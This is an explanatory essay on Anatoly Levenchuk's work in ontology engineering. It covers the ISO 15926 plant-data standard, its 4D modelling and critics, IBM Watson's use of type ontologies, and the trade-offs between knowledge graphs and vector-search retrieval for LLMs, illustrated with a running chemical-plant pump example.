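# Anatoly Levenchuk on ontology engineering, knowledge graphs and neurosymbolic AI

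## Levenchuk's engineering work and the ISO 15926 standard

Anatoly Levenchuk is a Russian strategy consultant and textbook author who has long worked in ontology engineering. Ontology engineers define the kinds of things in a field, and how they relate, precisely enough for a computer to use. Around 2012 he worked on software for ISO 15926, an international standard for exchanging data about oil, gas and other process plants, and his later opinions are hard to judge without knowing about that work. By 2023 he had concluded that neural networks had changed the nature of ontology work. He argued that AI systems need little formal ontology, that people should hold knowledge at several degrees of formality, and that reasoning belongs in architectures built around neural networks.

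Levenchuk described his early work in July 2023 while arguing with the logician John Sowa in Sowa's mailing-list thread *No difference between a data ontology and a world ontology*. He said he had worked on pattern recognition in chemistry since 1977 and on symbolic AI since 1980, and that a first ontology editor for an expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from specialists, followed in 1985. The Ontolog Forum profile *Anatoly Levenchuk* lists him as principal consultant on the reform of systems engineering in the nuclear industry from 2008 to 2011, and then on a semantic equipment catalogue for shipbuilding in 2011. The Russian company TechInvestLab produced the ISO 15926 software. Levenchuk is now science head of Aisystant, a school that teaches ontology engineering to engineers and managers alongside their more usual subjects.

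### The terms, in one plant

Picture a chemical plant with a cooling-water circuit, and in that circuit a place for a pump, which the drawings label P-101.

An ontology is an explicit account of what kinds of things exist in a subject area and how they are related. For this plant, it would include pumps, pipes and tanks, the fact that every centrifugal pump is a pump, and the relation "feeds", which can hold between a pump and a pipe. An upper ontology is a small set of very general types that cover the specialised ones. For example, "pump" belongs under "physical object", and the start-up of a pump belongs under "event". In *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking*, Levenchuk (2023) adds that the purpose of an ontology is to pick out the objects that are worth a person's attention. He treats an ontology as a guess, which people should correct when work based on it runs into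 trouble.

A knowledge graph stores particular facts, such as "P-101 feeds tank T-7", as named things joined by named relations. A triple store is a database that holds a knowledge graph as triples of subject, relation and object. A reasoner is a program that derives conclusions from these formal statements by fixed rules. If every centrifugal pump is a pump, and the machine at P-101 is a centrifugal pump, the reasoner adds that the machine is a pump.

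A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict and produce text. Given the plant's manuals, it can answer a question about the cooling pump in ordinary sentences, even though nobody has assigned the pump to a class. Its knowledge of pumps is a distributed representation, a pattern across many numbers with no single symbol for the concept. An engineer can find and correct the entry for P-101 in the triple store, but the network has no such entry. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic systems like the triple store. For example, a language model might read a maintenance report and write out triples, which a reasoner then checks against the plant's safety rules.

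### What ISO 15926 is for and how it works

A process plant lasts for decades, during which designers, contractors, equipment makers and operators must exchange information. They describe the same machine using different words, data fields and software. According to an explanatory paper on internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, ISO 15926 originated in ProcessBase, a 1991 European Union project to develop a data model for a plant's whole life. Plant owners, contractors and manufacturers continued developing the model until the International Organization for Standardization published it as Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2003).

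One advantage of a shared model is that it reduces the number of translations firms need. Twenty firms that translate directly between each other's formats need 190 pairwise translations (20 × 19 ÷ 2), but only twenty if each firm translates its own format to and from a common model.

The top layer of the common model is the Part 2 data model, an upper ontology of 201 types, with "thing" at the root and individuals, classes and relationships beneath it. Both Levenchuk and the model's best-known critic use the figure of 201, but 15926.blog, a site that documents the standard, gives 122 types for relationships and 93 others, a total of 215. These types are too general to specify a pump for an order. The layer below is a reference data library, a shared dictionary of equipment and properties in which PUMP alone has 258 specialisations. The library's main collection has 21,206 classes, each with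 its own web identifier and each assigned to one of the Part 2 types.

Teijgeler (2006), one of the data model's developers, used a pump to illustrate its layers in a post to a web-standards mailing list. The library has an entry CENTRIFUGAL PUMP, which is a kind of PUMP and has the Part 2 type "class of inanimate physical object". A supplier defines its Model AK150 as a kind of CENTRIFUGAL PUMP in its catalogue, and the project's own data identifies P-101 as an AK150. A buyer's software that doesn't recognise the model number can follow these links upward to identify P-101 as a centrifugal pump. Building the library is laborious, however, and Teijgeler expected that specifying which information matters for each class would take "one or two decades, or so".

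Templates help make the model usable. Most of what engineers want to record involves more than two things. A pump's rated power, for example, involves the pump, a property, a number and a unit. Expressing this in Part 2 types takes several statements, which a template combines into one line with blanks to fill in. POSC Caesar, the industry association that initiated the standard, describes a template as a predicate with any number of places, along with rules that define its meaning by expanding it into the underlying types.

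The developers wrote Part 2, the data model, in EXPRESS, a data-modelling language that Levenchuk calls very rarely used. Part 8 (ISO, 2011) gives rules for translating both the data model and the templates into RDF, the web's format for triples, and OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which ordinary reasoners can process. Part 12 (ISO, 2018) is an ontology in the newer OWL 2, part of which is suited to automated reasoning.

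### One position, two pumps

Suppose pump A is installed at P-101 until June, when a fitter removes it for repair and installs pump B. P-101 can't be either pump. If it were pump A, it would be on a workshop bench in July, which no operator would accept. If it were pump B, it would have been in the stores all spring. P-101 is also more than a label, because it has a maintenance history and can leak.

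ISO 15926 deals with this through 4D extensionalism, the view that objects extend through time as well as space, and that two objects filling the same region of space-time are one object. On this view, pump A extends in time from its manufacture to its scrapping. The stretch of it that sits in the cooling circuit until June is a temporal part of the pump, much as the impeller is a spatial part. P-101 consists of that stretch of A followed by the stretch of B that begins in June. The stretch of A and the matching stretch of P-101 fill the same region of space-time, so they are one object, which is part of both A and P-101.

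Leal (2016), in *The ISO 15926 4D approach*, shows how a reasoner can use temporal parts to find invalid installations. In the example, fitters install pump 98/1234 at P-101 on 27 May 2010 and remove it on 18 September 2014. The data represent that period with one object, which is a temporal part of both pump 98/1234 and P-101. P-101 is classified by role as a cooling-water pump, and pump 98/1234 is classified by manufacture as a model W-5678. Leal adds rules that a temporal part of a cooling-water pump is itself a cooling-water pump, and likewise for the model. These rules have to be written out because they don't hold for every class. For example, a temporal part of a ten-year project is not a ten-year project. The reasoner can then derive that the shared object is both a cooling-water pump and a W-5678. If an engineer has recorded that the W-5678 is unsuitable for cooling water, the reasoner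 marks the installation as invalid. It also finds the installation invalid because every W-5678 has a rated driver power of 1.5 kW and P-101 requires at least 2 kW.

The result is elegant, but it is a teaching example with a handful of statements and doesn't show how a reasoner would handle a whole refinery's data.

The approach is weak at handling gaps. If P-101 stands empty for a week between pumps, the position contains no matter for that week. Ontolog Forum's *Ontolog invited Speaker Presentation* (2006) records a similar question to Matthew West, then at Shell and one of the standard's main technical contributors. Kevin Lynch, a listener, pointed to the Golden Pavilion in Kyoto, which people still regard as the same temple although it has been destroyed and rebuilt several times. A 4D modeller can reply that an object may consist of stretches separated in time. But then something other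 than its shape in space-time has to determine which stretches belong together, and for P-101 this is its role in the plant.

The standard's own specialists also disagree about the pump example. 15926.blog's *Why FunctionalPhysicalObject and MaterializedPhysicalObject must be deprecated* (2024) keeps temporal parts but gives the position, or "tag", and the physical asset separate ones, connected by a relationship called Implementation. This is closer to how contractors hand over data to owners, with tag and equipment in separate records. But somebody must write an extra rule to apply the power rating to the occupied position. In Leal's version the rating applies automatically, because the position and the asset share one temporal part.

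Levenchuk's favourite example of a related point, that an object can be divided into parts in more than one way, is a pair of scissors. To the person cutting paper, Levenchuk writes, scissors consist of a cutting unit and a handle. To the factory engineer, they consist of two halves and a screw. Both lists are complete, but each half has one blade and one finger loop, so neither half is the cutting unit or the handle. The functional parts exist for someone thinking about the scissors in use, and the constructional parts for someone who has to make them. Levenchuk complains that people asked for the functional parts tend to imagine an exploded assembly diagram, which shows a thing that is not in operation. An ontology for engineers has to record both divisions and distinguish between them.

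### The .15926 tools

TechInvestLab contributed software for engineers, the .15926 Editor (pronounced "dot 15926"). It describes the editor as a free, open-source program for exploring existing reference data in as many formats as possible, verifying it, and creating more, including automatically from outside sources such as spreadsheets. The aim was for it to become the standard editor for ISO 15926, as Protégé had for OWL.

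The company built a method around the editor. A guide for beginners explained how to engineer reference data. TabLan, a table language published in 2013, was designed for the earlier step of turning a technical document in ordinary prose into a formal model. An engineer restated the document's content in TabLan tables, which the editor converted into RDF and OWL. TechInvestLab and the language-software company ABBYY also began to study whether a parser could do the restating, by comparing the parser's analysis of sentences with models that people had made by hand. SearchLan, which the company presented at a conference in Stavanger in 2012, added semantic search, which looks for types and relations rather than matching words. The editor's output could be loaded directly into a triple store. TechInvestLab supplied instructions for setting one up but warned that they were a proof of concept,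 not a guide to an industrial system. In September 2014 the company produced a demonstration for FIATECH, an industry consortium, of how to capture a buyer's data requirements for equipment and assess whether a manufacturer's product met them.

Levenchuk presented the method at an online panel in February 2013. In the chat, logged in Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2013* (2013), he wrote that programming, data modelling and ontology work are the same activity under different names, because in each, people engineer a formal system that a machine can execute and that represents something in the real world. Hans Polzer objected that the fields differ in what they model, and that forcing them together where the differences are essential produces standards nobody follows. Levenchuk answered that calling tigers and lions mammals doesn't require anyone to ignore the stripes, and Polzer replied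 that the fields have different names for a reason.

In July 2023 Levenchuk wrote that development of the editor had stopped eight years earlier, in about 2015. That is consistent with the last update TechInvestLab lists for it, in September 2014. The editor did not become a widely used tool like Protégé. Levenchuk dates the peak of this line of formal systems ontology to 2008 to 2013, and by 2023 he was calling semantic technologies niche.

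### Smith's criticism and the defence

The sharpest attack on ISO 15926 came well before any of this. In March 2006, West had presented the standard at a summit on upper ontologies as a framework for general use well beyond oil and gas. Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, assessed it on those terms in *Against Idiosyncrasy in Ontology Development* (Smith, 2006) and argued that it fails as an upper ontology. He expressly left aside whether it meets the data needs of the industry that built it.

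Some of the faults are omissions. Of the 201 terms, 88 have the form "class of X", and in many cases the model has no term for X itself. It contains "class of person" and "class of organism" but neither "person" nor "organism", although it includes a term as specific as "representation of Gregorian date and UTC time". Smith wrote that if an ontology needs classes of things, it should have one general device for forming them rather than a long ad hoc list.

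The definitions also have faults. ISO 15926 defines an integer number as an arithmetic number "that is an integer number", and a class as a thing that is "an understanding of the nature of things", without explaining what an understanding is. It also uses terms inconsistently. "Individual" often stands for "possible individual", which the documentation defines as a thing that exists in space and time and then extends to fictional things. Smith concluded that ISO 15926 is not an ontology at all. He compared it to the notation for recording chess games, which is useful but is not a theory of chess.

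Flaws in the prose definitions matter because people use those definitions to decide which type a new piece of equipment belongs to, even though a reasoner doesn't process them. If two engineers understand "class" or "individual" differently, they will classify the same valve differently, and the data exchange that the standard exists to support will fail for that valve.

Smith was not neutral, since he leads the team behind Basic Formal Ontology, a rival upper ontology, but the integer definition is circular regardless. The University at Buffalo (2022) announced that Basic Formal Ontology had won recognition as conforming to a joint international standard for top-level ontologies.

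The defenders have a fair explanation for the "class of" terms. Entries in the reference library, such as CENTRIFUGAL PUMP, are classes, and Part 2 has to provide types for them. West explained on a mailing list that "class of individual" covers classes whose members are individual things, and "class of class" covers classes one level up. This accounts for the pattern but not for the ad hoc list, and Leal's OWL version rather supports Smith here. It puts "pump" directly under "physical object" and uses OWL's built-in notion of a class, and all its conclusions follow without any "class of" types. The defenders have conceded the point about missing terms. A 15926.blog page on extending the data model says that Person, Organization and others were "forgotten" in Part 2, and proposes adding them.

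The best case for the standard comes from a British effort to connect data about buildings and infrastructure. The Centre for Digital Built Britain's *The Approach to Develop the Foundation Data Model* starts from 36 top-level ontologies and selects those that are rooted in science and engineering, open to extension by independent teams, and stable and simple enough to build on. Four met every requirement, including ISO 15926-2, and all four were four-dimensional. A 4D ontology is simpler because it needs fewer entities and relationships. For example, a lorry that picks up a steel vessel on private land becomes an "abnormal load", with its own regulations, when it drives onto the highway. An ontology that separates objects from activities needs one entity for the lorry in that state, another for the journey, and a relationship between them. A 4D ontology represents both as a single temporal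 part of the lorry, which keeps all the information about it in one place.

It is unclear how much weight the selection deserves, because people with a stake in the winners set the test. West co-wrote the survey behind it, *A Survey of Top-Level Ontologies* (Partridge, Mitchell and colleagues, 2020). Ontolog Forum's *Matthew West OBE* names him as both a key contributor to ISO 15926 and the technical lead of the British programme. Chris Partridge, the lead author, had helped develop BORO, the ontology on which all four finalists are founded. The preference for not separating objects from activities also favoured 4D candidates from the outset. The survey team's argument about the lorry is still a good one, but it addresses the design of the standard and does not fix a circular definition. Most of Smith's complaints concern the execution.

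Smith was therefore largely right about ISO 15926 as a general upper ontology, while its defenders were right about its use for exchanging plant data, which he never disputed. Work on that use has continued. ISO (2024) updated the reference data to reflect recent projects, and ISO (2026) published a separate part for the standard's vocabulary in June 2026, twenty years after Smith's paper.

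## How much formal ontology an AI system needs

By 2023 Levenchuk thought formal ontology, the kind of work he had done on ISO 15926, had lost its place in AI. In his history of systems thinking, he writes that public interest in logic-based ontologies faded after 2013, and that people stopped regarding them as a step towards AI. Renaming formal ontologies "knowledge graphs" didn't change this. The semantic web, a plan to publish data online in a form that programs could reason over, also didn't become the "Web 3.0" its supporters expected.

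Levenchuk gives no figures for this decline, but ontologists noticed something similar at the time. Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2014 session-03 Track-B* (2014) records that the organisers of an annual online conference on ontology wrote in early 2014 that ontologies appeared to have had little impact within big-data applications. A technology that has failed as a route to AI may still be useful as part of an AI system, and Levenchuk and Sowa argued in July 2023 about how useful.

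### Levenchuk's argument

The argument centered on Watson, the IBM question-answering system that beat two former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Sowa had written that year that Watson was more successful than Cyc, a project to encode knowledge as logical axioms, because Watson's builders worked on real questions from the start and didn't waste time defining millions of axioms. In Sowa's thread, Levenchuk quoted this back to him and added, with a smiley, "The less ontology work, the better, sure".

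Levenchuk argued that people who build a question-answering system can't foresee what its users will ask, even in a narrow field, so they can't decide beforehand which facts to encode. He made an exception for questions known in advance, such as those in Sowa's project to find errors in old COBOL software. He said an ordinary algorithm could do such work, even one written in Fortran.

His next premise was that compressing a text into a small set of relations loses information that some users will ask about. Watson's builders therefore left their encyclopaedias, screenplays and fiction as text. As Levenchuk remembered it, they used only an upper ontology of a couple of hundred terms, which improved the rate of valid answers by 12 to 14%. He said that industrial users of ISO 15926 had similarly used only the 201 upper types from a huge knowledge graph. By 2023 even an upper ontology seemed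 unnecessary to him, because a vector database could find the relevant text and pass it to an LLM.

### What one triple loses

To see the loss, suppose a fitter at the chemical plant writes this note:

> Changed the seal on P-101 again, third since March. It only leaks when T-7 is nearly empty, so I don't think the seal is the problem. Night shift say it rattles first.

A clerk turns the note into one triple, "P-101 has-fault leaking-seal". The triple is enough to find every pump that has had a leaking seal. But it doesn't help a manager who wants to know why P-101 keeps leaking, and it may mislead her because it omits the fitter's doubt that the seal is at fault. It also omits the rattle and the link with the tank level.

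An ontologist could fairly reply that this is a poor encoding, since more triples could record the three replacements, the level in T-7 and the fitter's doubt. But each triple needs a relation that somebody has already defined, and few designers of a pump database would think to include noises reported by the night shift. The information is lost mainly because designers have to decide in advance what will matter, and less because of the triple format. The loss does little harm if the plant keeps the note and links the triple to it.

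### What Watson used

IBM's own accounts support Levenchuk on the main point. Kalyanpur, Murdock and colleagues (2011), in *Leveraging Community-Built Knowledge for Type Coercion in Question Answering*, found that nearly any English word can name the type of answer a *Jeopardy!* clue calls for. No fixed list of types would have covered their examples, which include "conveyance" (for a hot-air balloon) and "scarefest" (for *Rosemary's Baby*).

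Levenchuk also seems to have remembered the gist of IBM's position correctly. He was probably recalling the session of 30 January 2014, which he attended and where Chris Welty of IBM spoke about Watson. A participant asked Welty why Watson didn't convert questions into formal queries and answer them by reasoning. According to Ontolog Forum's chat log, Welty replied that nobody could do the conversion reliably and that the knowledge needed for the answers was in text, not in logic. In his summary of the talk, Welty said that semantic technology helped Watson match two passages better but did not contain the answers.

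Watson used ontology mainly to check whether a candidate answer was the right type of thing. For example, one clue in the category "Poets & Poetry" described a man who had worked in a Yukon bank before "he published 'Songs of a Sourdough' in 1907". Watson first collected candidates without regard to type. It then matched each candidate to an entity, looked up that entity's types, and compared them with "poet". A candidate scored 1 if its type fell under the requested type and −1 if the two were incompatible. Watson weighed this score alongside many others, so a bad type score didn't necessarily rule a candidate out.

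The types came from YAGO, a taxonomy of more than 100,000 types linked to Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. YAGO didn't state which types exclude each other, so the IBM team added about 200 such statements by hand, all between very general types. A reasoner expanded these to more than 100,000. For example, if no person is a geopolitical entity, then no musician is a country. Levenchuk may be remembering these 200 statements when he refers to a "couple of hundred terms". If so, he is describing only the small part of Watson's large ontology that IBM's team wrote.

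Kalyanpur and colleagues measured the benefit on 3,508 *Jeopardy!* questions the system had not seen. They compared YAGO with two informal sources of types, Wikipedia's categories and lists. They did this in both the full system and a stripped-down version that otherwise ranked candidates mostly by their search results.

| Type checking added | Correct, stripped-down system | Correct, full Watson |
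|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 65.6% |
| YAGO | 54.4% | 68.6% |
| Wikipedia categories | 54.7% | 67.1% |
| Wikipedia lists | 53.8% | 67.4% |
| All three | 56.5% | 69.0% |

In the full system, YAGO alone added 3.0 percentage points, far less than Levenchuk's 12 to 14%. His figure could be a relative increase, since 56.5% is about 13% higher than 50.1%, or it could include other type checkers that this test left out. Either way, it overstates what the formal ontology contributed.

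The smaller number supports his case. Wikipedia's categories and lists are plain-English labels that volunteers made for other purposes, yet in the full Watson system each produced at least half the gain that YAGO did. In the stripped-down system, the categories did slightly better than YAGO. IBM researchers also built a type checker around an ontology designed for *Jeopardy!*, but it made no difference to Watson's performance, and they left it out of the final system.

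Sowa drew a different lesson from Watson. He said IBM had started with a reasoning engine designed for RDF, found it hopelessly slow, and brought the linguist-programmer Michael McCord back from retirement to replace it with one written in Prolog. Prolog is a language in which programmers write facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them.

*Natural Language Processing With Prolog in the IBM Watson System* (Lally and Fodor, 2011) describes Watson's Prolog rules. A parser analysed the clue's grammar, and Watson stored the result as facts: "publish" is a verb, its subject is "he", and its object is "Songs of a Sourdough". One rule covered verbs such as "write" and "publish". If the subject could be an author and the object a composition, the rule concluded that the subject was the author of the object. Another rule found the same relation in the phrase "Songs of a Sourdough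 by Robert W. Service". Because the clue and the phrase shared this relation, Watson could count the phrase as good evidence for Service.

Sowa was right that this mattered. McCord, Murdock and Boguraev (2012) write in *Deep parsing in Watson* that the parser and its related components provided Watson's core language processing. Levenchuk's description of Watson as a machine for processing full texts leaves them out. But the rules were about English sentences and contained next to nothing about poets or the Yukon. They also worked alongside hundreds of other algorithms, many of them statistical. Lally and Fodor say that Prolog replaced IBM's own pattern-matching software, and they don't mention an RDF engine. Watson therefore needed a lot of formal machinery to read text but rather little formal ontology of the world. An LLM can now do that kind of reading without handwritten grammar rules,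 so Sowa's reply is a weaker objection than it would have been in 2011.

Levenchuk's other case, ISO 15926, is less convincing. He offered no evidence that the upper types alone were enough for industrial users, and in the AK150 example the useful link is to CENTRIFUGAL PUMP, which is in the reference library. With only the upper types, a buyer's software could identify the AK150 as a class of inanimate physical object, but not as a pump.

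### How a vector database feeds an LLM

Levenchuk had a working example of the alternative. On 28 March 2023 Aisystant began using a chatbot that answers students' questions about its courses. It runs on LangChain, a framework for connecting LLMs to other programs and data, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which Levenchuk chose because it was cheap and good enough for simple questions. The textbooks and the answers are in Russian. When a student enters "What is ontology?", the chatbot returns a paragraph written by the LLM, followed by links to the most relevant parts of the courses.

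A system of this kind prepares its texts in advance. A program cuts them into passages, and a neural network converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network has been trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The database stores each vector with its passage.

When a question arrives, the same network converts it into a vector too, and the database looks for the passages whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

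similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the question's vector was (3, 4). A passage at (4, 3) would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. The database returns the few passages with the highest scores. The program then puts them into the LLM's prompt with the question, and the LLM writes an answer from them.

To find out from a triple store which pumps feed tank T-7, an engineer writes a query with a blank in it, "?pump feeds T-7", and the store returns everything that fills the blank. The result is exact, and complete as far as the recorded facts go. But if whoever entered the data called the relation "supplies", the query returns nothing, whereas a vector search would probably still find a passage with that word in it.

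### What vector search loses

Turning a paragraph into a vector also loses information, so the vector for "the seal failed" can end up close to the vector for "the seal did not fail". This loss is less serious than the loss in a triple, because the LLM receives the original passage rather than the vector. If the search finds a fitter's note, the LLM receives the fitter's doubts about the seal as they were written.

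That condition is harder to meet for some questions than for others. Suppose the manager asks how many pumps have needed more than two new seals this year. The answer may depend on 140 notes, and a search that returns only the five best matches can't supply it. A triple store can count the pumps if somebody has recorded the seal replacements in it.

Questions that need several steps cause a related problem. Suppose the maker recalls the AK150 and someone asks which tanks are at risk. One document identifies P-101 as an AK150, and another shows that P-101 feeds T-7. The second document never mentions the AK150, so its vector may be far from the question's. In a graph, both facts are linked to P-101, so a query can go from the AK150 through P-101 to T-7.

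An LLM can work around some of this by searching repeatedly or writing a program to do the counting. A small collection can also fit entirely in the prompt. Levenchuk pointed out in July 2023 that Anthropic's Claude 2 could already take in hundreds of pages at once, which is enough for a textbook but not for thirty years of a refinery's maintenance records.

Graphs also have an advantage in provenance, the record of where a fact came from, because an engineer can attach a source and a date to a single triple. Aisystant's chatbot links to the relevant parts of the courses, which answers Sowa's complaint that LLMs give readers no references to check. But the link only shows which text the LLM was given, so the student still has to read that text to find out whether the answer follows from it.

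### Idehen's case for knowledge bases

Kingsley Idehen, founder of the database company OpenLink Software, made a similar point in Sowa's thread. He had been experimenting with ChatGPT and similar tools since November 2022 and had concluded that a good language processor is not the same as a knowledge base. He argued that the safe way to use an LLM was to couple it loosely with a knowledge base for the relevant field. OpenLink's own support assistant did this by connecting ChatGPT to the company's database through SPARQL, the standard query language for triples.

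Levenchuk answered that they were talking about the same thing under different names, because a vector database is how people build a domain-specific knowledge base for an LLM. Idehen more or less accepted this. He concluded that everyone agreed LLMs needed to be coupled with a knowledge base, plus some software for reasoning, to be useful for more than demonstrations.

Levenchuk and Idehen settled the question a little too easily, because the two kinds of store aren't interchangeable. Levenchuk was right that both systems give the LLM facts from outside, which was Idehen's main concern. But with rules like Leal's, software working on triples will reject an underpowered pump every time. A vector database can only return passages containing the power figures, and the LLM then has to detect the conflict. The difference might matter to a plant operator, though not to a student who wants to know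 what ontology is.

Watson had used both kinds of source, which may be why each side could cite it as support. Idehen (2013) had recommended to the same forum a presentation on the role of linked data in Watson. Linked data consists of published triples, such as those in DBpedia, a collection of facts from Wikipedia.

### Comparisons with and without an ontology

Researchers have more recently tested whether an ontology improves an LLM's answers. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues (2025) put the whole Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes and 800 axioms, into the prompt. They wrote 60 questions about it and discarded nine as flawed. Six models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, answered the remaining 51 questions with and without the ontology. The researchers scored each answer by its cosine similarity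 to a reference answer, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

The larger models improved when given the ontology in RDF. The largest Qwen model's score rose from 45.7 to 60.3 and the largest Llama model's from 46.4 to 55.2, but the smallest Qwen model's fell from 39.7 to 34.7. The notation made a surprising difference. When the researchers gave the largest Llama model the same ontology in another standard syntax, it scored 39.7, lower than with no ontology. Even with RDF, its score on questions that required combining several logical conditions fell from 46.2 to 36.0. The largest Qwen model's score on those questions rose from 33.9 to 45.4, but there were only six of them.

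These results are less favourable to formal ontology than they look. One question was which pizzas have both onion and pepper toppings, and the reference answer was Pollo Ad Astra, Sloppy Giuseppe and Cajun. A model that hasn't seen the ontology can hardly know which pizzas its designers included. So the improvement shows that LLMs answer better when they have the relevant facts, which Levenchuk would expect, since his chatbot depends on giving an LLM such facts. To show that formality helps, the researchers would have had to give the models the same facts in ordinary prose and compare the scores. The effect of notation suggests that the models might have done well with prose.

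Peixoto, Ferreira and colleagues come closer to testing formality itself in *Ontology-driven context engineering for semantically-aware chatbot responses*. They worked with a company in the Brazilian financial system, where a chatbot that omits a step may leave a client unable to activate an account. Their "light" method chose material for the prompt using only the links in a knowledge graph. Their "deep" method also reasoned with an ontology built on UFO, an upper ontology. The deep method found more of the relevant entities and produced more complete answers. This result is evidence against "the less ontology work, the better", at least where the rules of a business determine what a complete answer is. But the study compared ways of using an ontology, so it doesn't show whether vector search over the company's documents would have done as well with less work.

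An ontology can also help after the LLM has produced something. In a review of earlier research, Babaei Giglou and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Dean Allemang and Juan Sequeda in which an LLM writes database queries and software uses an ontology to find and repair the invalid ones, with significant gains in accuracy. Prose could not easily replace the ontology there, because the software needs rules it can execute. Levenchuk's argument is stronger for systems that find and explain what people have written than for systems that check it.

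## Degrees of formality, and moving between them

Levenchuk thinks people should keep knowledge about something like pump P-101 in several forms at once, from a fitter's note to a set of triples. In Sowa's July 2023 thread, Levenchuk described a spectrum of formality for ontologies, with informal text and neural networks at one end, probabilistic methods in the middle, and strict logic at the other end. He also included pseudocode, the half-English notation programmers use to sketch algorithms.

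Levenchuk argued that only very important things need full formalisation, and that identifying them takes reasoning that is not very formal. For example, an engineer deciding which of a plant's rules to make machine-checkable has to start from the rules as people wrote them.

Sowa replied that Prolog already handles probabilistic and vague reasoning, because a program can reason formally about uncertain statements. In *All models are wrong, but some are useful*, Sowa (2025) later wrote that every program on a digital computer is formal, since it can only manipulate strings of bits. That is true of an LLM's arithmetic, but no rule states which of its numbers represent pumps. The spectrum concerns how strictly an expression fixes its meaning, so a formal program can still hold a loose idea of a pump. In the same message, Sowa wrote that the hardest part of ontology is the informal understanding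 that comes first. He and Levenchuk therefore agree that the work starts informally, but differ over how much informal material should remain in the finished system.

### Probability, between prose and logic

Levenchuk said the spectrum was "not about fuzzy sets". Fuzzy logic deals with vague words. If tank T-7 is 12% full, the statement "T-7 is nearly empty" might be true to degree 0.7, even when the exact level is known. A probability of 0.7 that a seal is cracked instead measures how strongly the evidence supports a crack. The seal is either cracked or sound, and inspecting it would settle the question.

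Bayesian inference revises probabilities as evidence arrives, and Levenchuk called strict logic a radical form of it. To see why, let A be "the seal is cracked" and B be "the pump leaks". Suppose A has a probability of 0.8, and B has a probability of 0.9 if A is true. The pump might also leak with a sound seal, with some unknown probability x:

P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + x × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.2x

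Since x lies between 0 and 1, P(B) lies between 0.72 and 0.92. If the seal is certainly cracked and a cracked seal always leaks, both probabilities become 1, the term with x disappears, and P(B) is exactly 1. This is the basic step of logical deduction: A is true, A implies B, so B is true.

Levenchuk is right about this step, but in logic a rule such as "every pump that feeds a tank has a valve" also needs variables and relations, which probabilities alone don't supply. Certainty matters more as an argument gets longer. A deduction from certain premises is as secure at the twentieth step as at the first, but if each step is only 95% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

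Levenchuk's spectrum also includes "quantum-like" inference, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not its physics. It suits cases where answering one question changes the answer to the next, as can happen in a questionnaire. It adds an "interference" term to the formula for P(B). In the simplest version, with two yes-or-no questions and the same 0.8 and 0.9, x has to be 0.1. Ordinary probability then gives 0.74, and interference can move this by up to 0.24 either way. If nobody has asked about A first, the chance of a yes to B can therefore be anything from 0.50 to 0.98, which is wider than the ordinary range.

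Quantum-like inference is the least supported part of the spectrum. Levenchuk supported it with links to research on quantum-like models of biology and human decision-making, and to the theoretical paper *Emergent Quantumness in Neural Networks*, but he gave no example in which such inference improved a knowledge base. An ordinary probability model can also account for the order of questions by treating it as a variable.

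### Two theories of concepts

Levenchuk pairs the ends of the spectrum with two theories of concepts from philosophy and psychology. In one, called the theory theory, a concept gets its content from its place in a body of beliefs. Someone has the concept of a pump if they know that pumps add energy to a liquid, need power and have a rated flow. In the other, prototype theory, people recognise a pump by its resemblance to typical pumps.

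The theories can disagree about an air-lift pump, which looks like a pipe but works as a pump. Air blown in at the bottom forms bubbles that carry water upward.

Levenchuk associates the theory theory with triple stores and logic, which he recommends for finding contradictions. He associates prototypes with LLMs and vector databases, which he recommends for guessing and for combining ideas from different fields. This makes sense because statements can contradict each other only if their terms are fairly exact, while an object can resemble both a pipe and a pump without conflict.

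The pairing describes the tools only loosely. An OWL class defined by strict conditions is closer to a third theory, in which a concept is simply a definition, and an LLM trained on engineering textbooks can explain why an air-lift pump is a pump.

### The six-step cycle

Levenchuk argued that creative work needs both ends of the spectrum, and he described a cycle for moving between them. He based it on three existing practices: systems think-activity methodology, a Russian school of organised group thinking; TRIZ, a Soviet method of inventing by resolving contradictions; and the theory of constraints, a management method that looks for bottlenecks. The steps are:

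1. Formalise the subject using common sense, giving every object and relation a strict type.
2. Find the contradictions, which are errors in the knowledge.
3. Loosen most of the strict types, and use metaphors and blends of ideas.
4. Guess, more or less at random, at concepts that common sense lacks.
5. Formalise the subject again with the new concepts.
6. Go back to step 2, and repeat until no contradictions remain.

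For example, the fitter noted that pump P-101 has had three new seals since March, leaks only when T-7 is nearly empty, and rattles before it leaks.

Suppose the plant's database contains two common-sense rules. A leak at the pump's seal means the seal is faulty, and a seal has no faults in its first month. If the seal leaks a week after it was last replaced, the rules imply that it is both faulty and not faulty.

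The engineer then stops insisting that the fault belongs to the seal and asks what the problem resembles. One comparison is a cyclist cresting a hill, whose pedals spin too fast when the resistance drops. P-101 fills T-7 from below, so perhaps it has too little to push against when the tank is low. Other guesses might be air in the line or a loose bracket, and most such guesses will be wrong.

To formalise the cycling idea, the engineer adds a type called "operating fault", which belongs to a pump and a tank together over some period. Under the new rules, a low level in T-7 raises the flow through P-101, and too high a flow makes bubbles form and collapse in the pump, which causes the rattle. The vibration then makes even a sound seal leak, so the seal can now be new, sound and leaking without contradiction. The remedy is to restrict the flow while the tank is low, and a fourth seal would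 waste money.

However, the engineer could also have removed the contradiction by inventing a bad batch of seals. In *What about next year's Summit*, Shkotin (2024) told the Ontolog forum that every statement in a formal ontology needs justification and that consistency is not enough. For P-101, somebody has to measure the flow. The cycle as Levenchuk listed it ends when no contradictions remain, so it needs a further test against the world.

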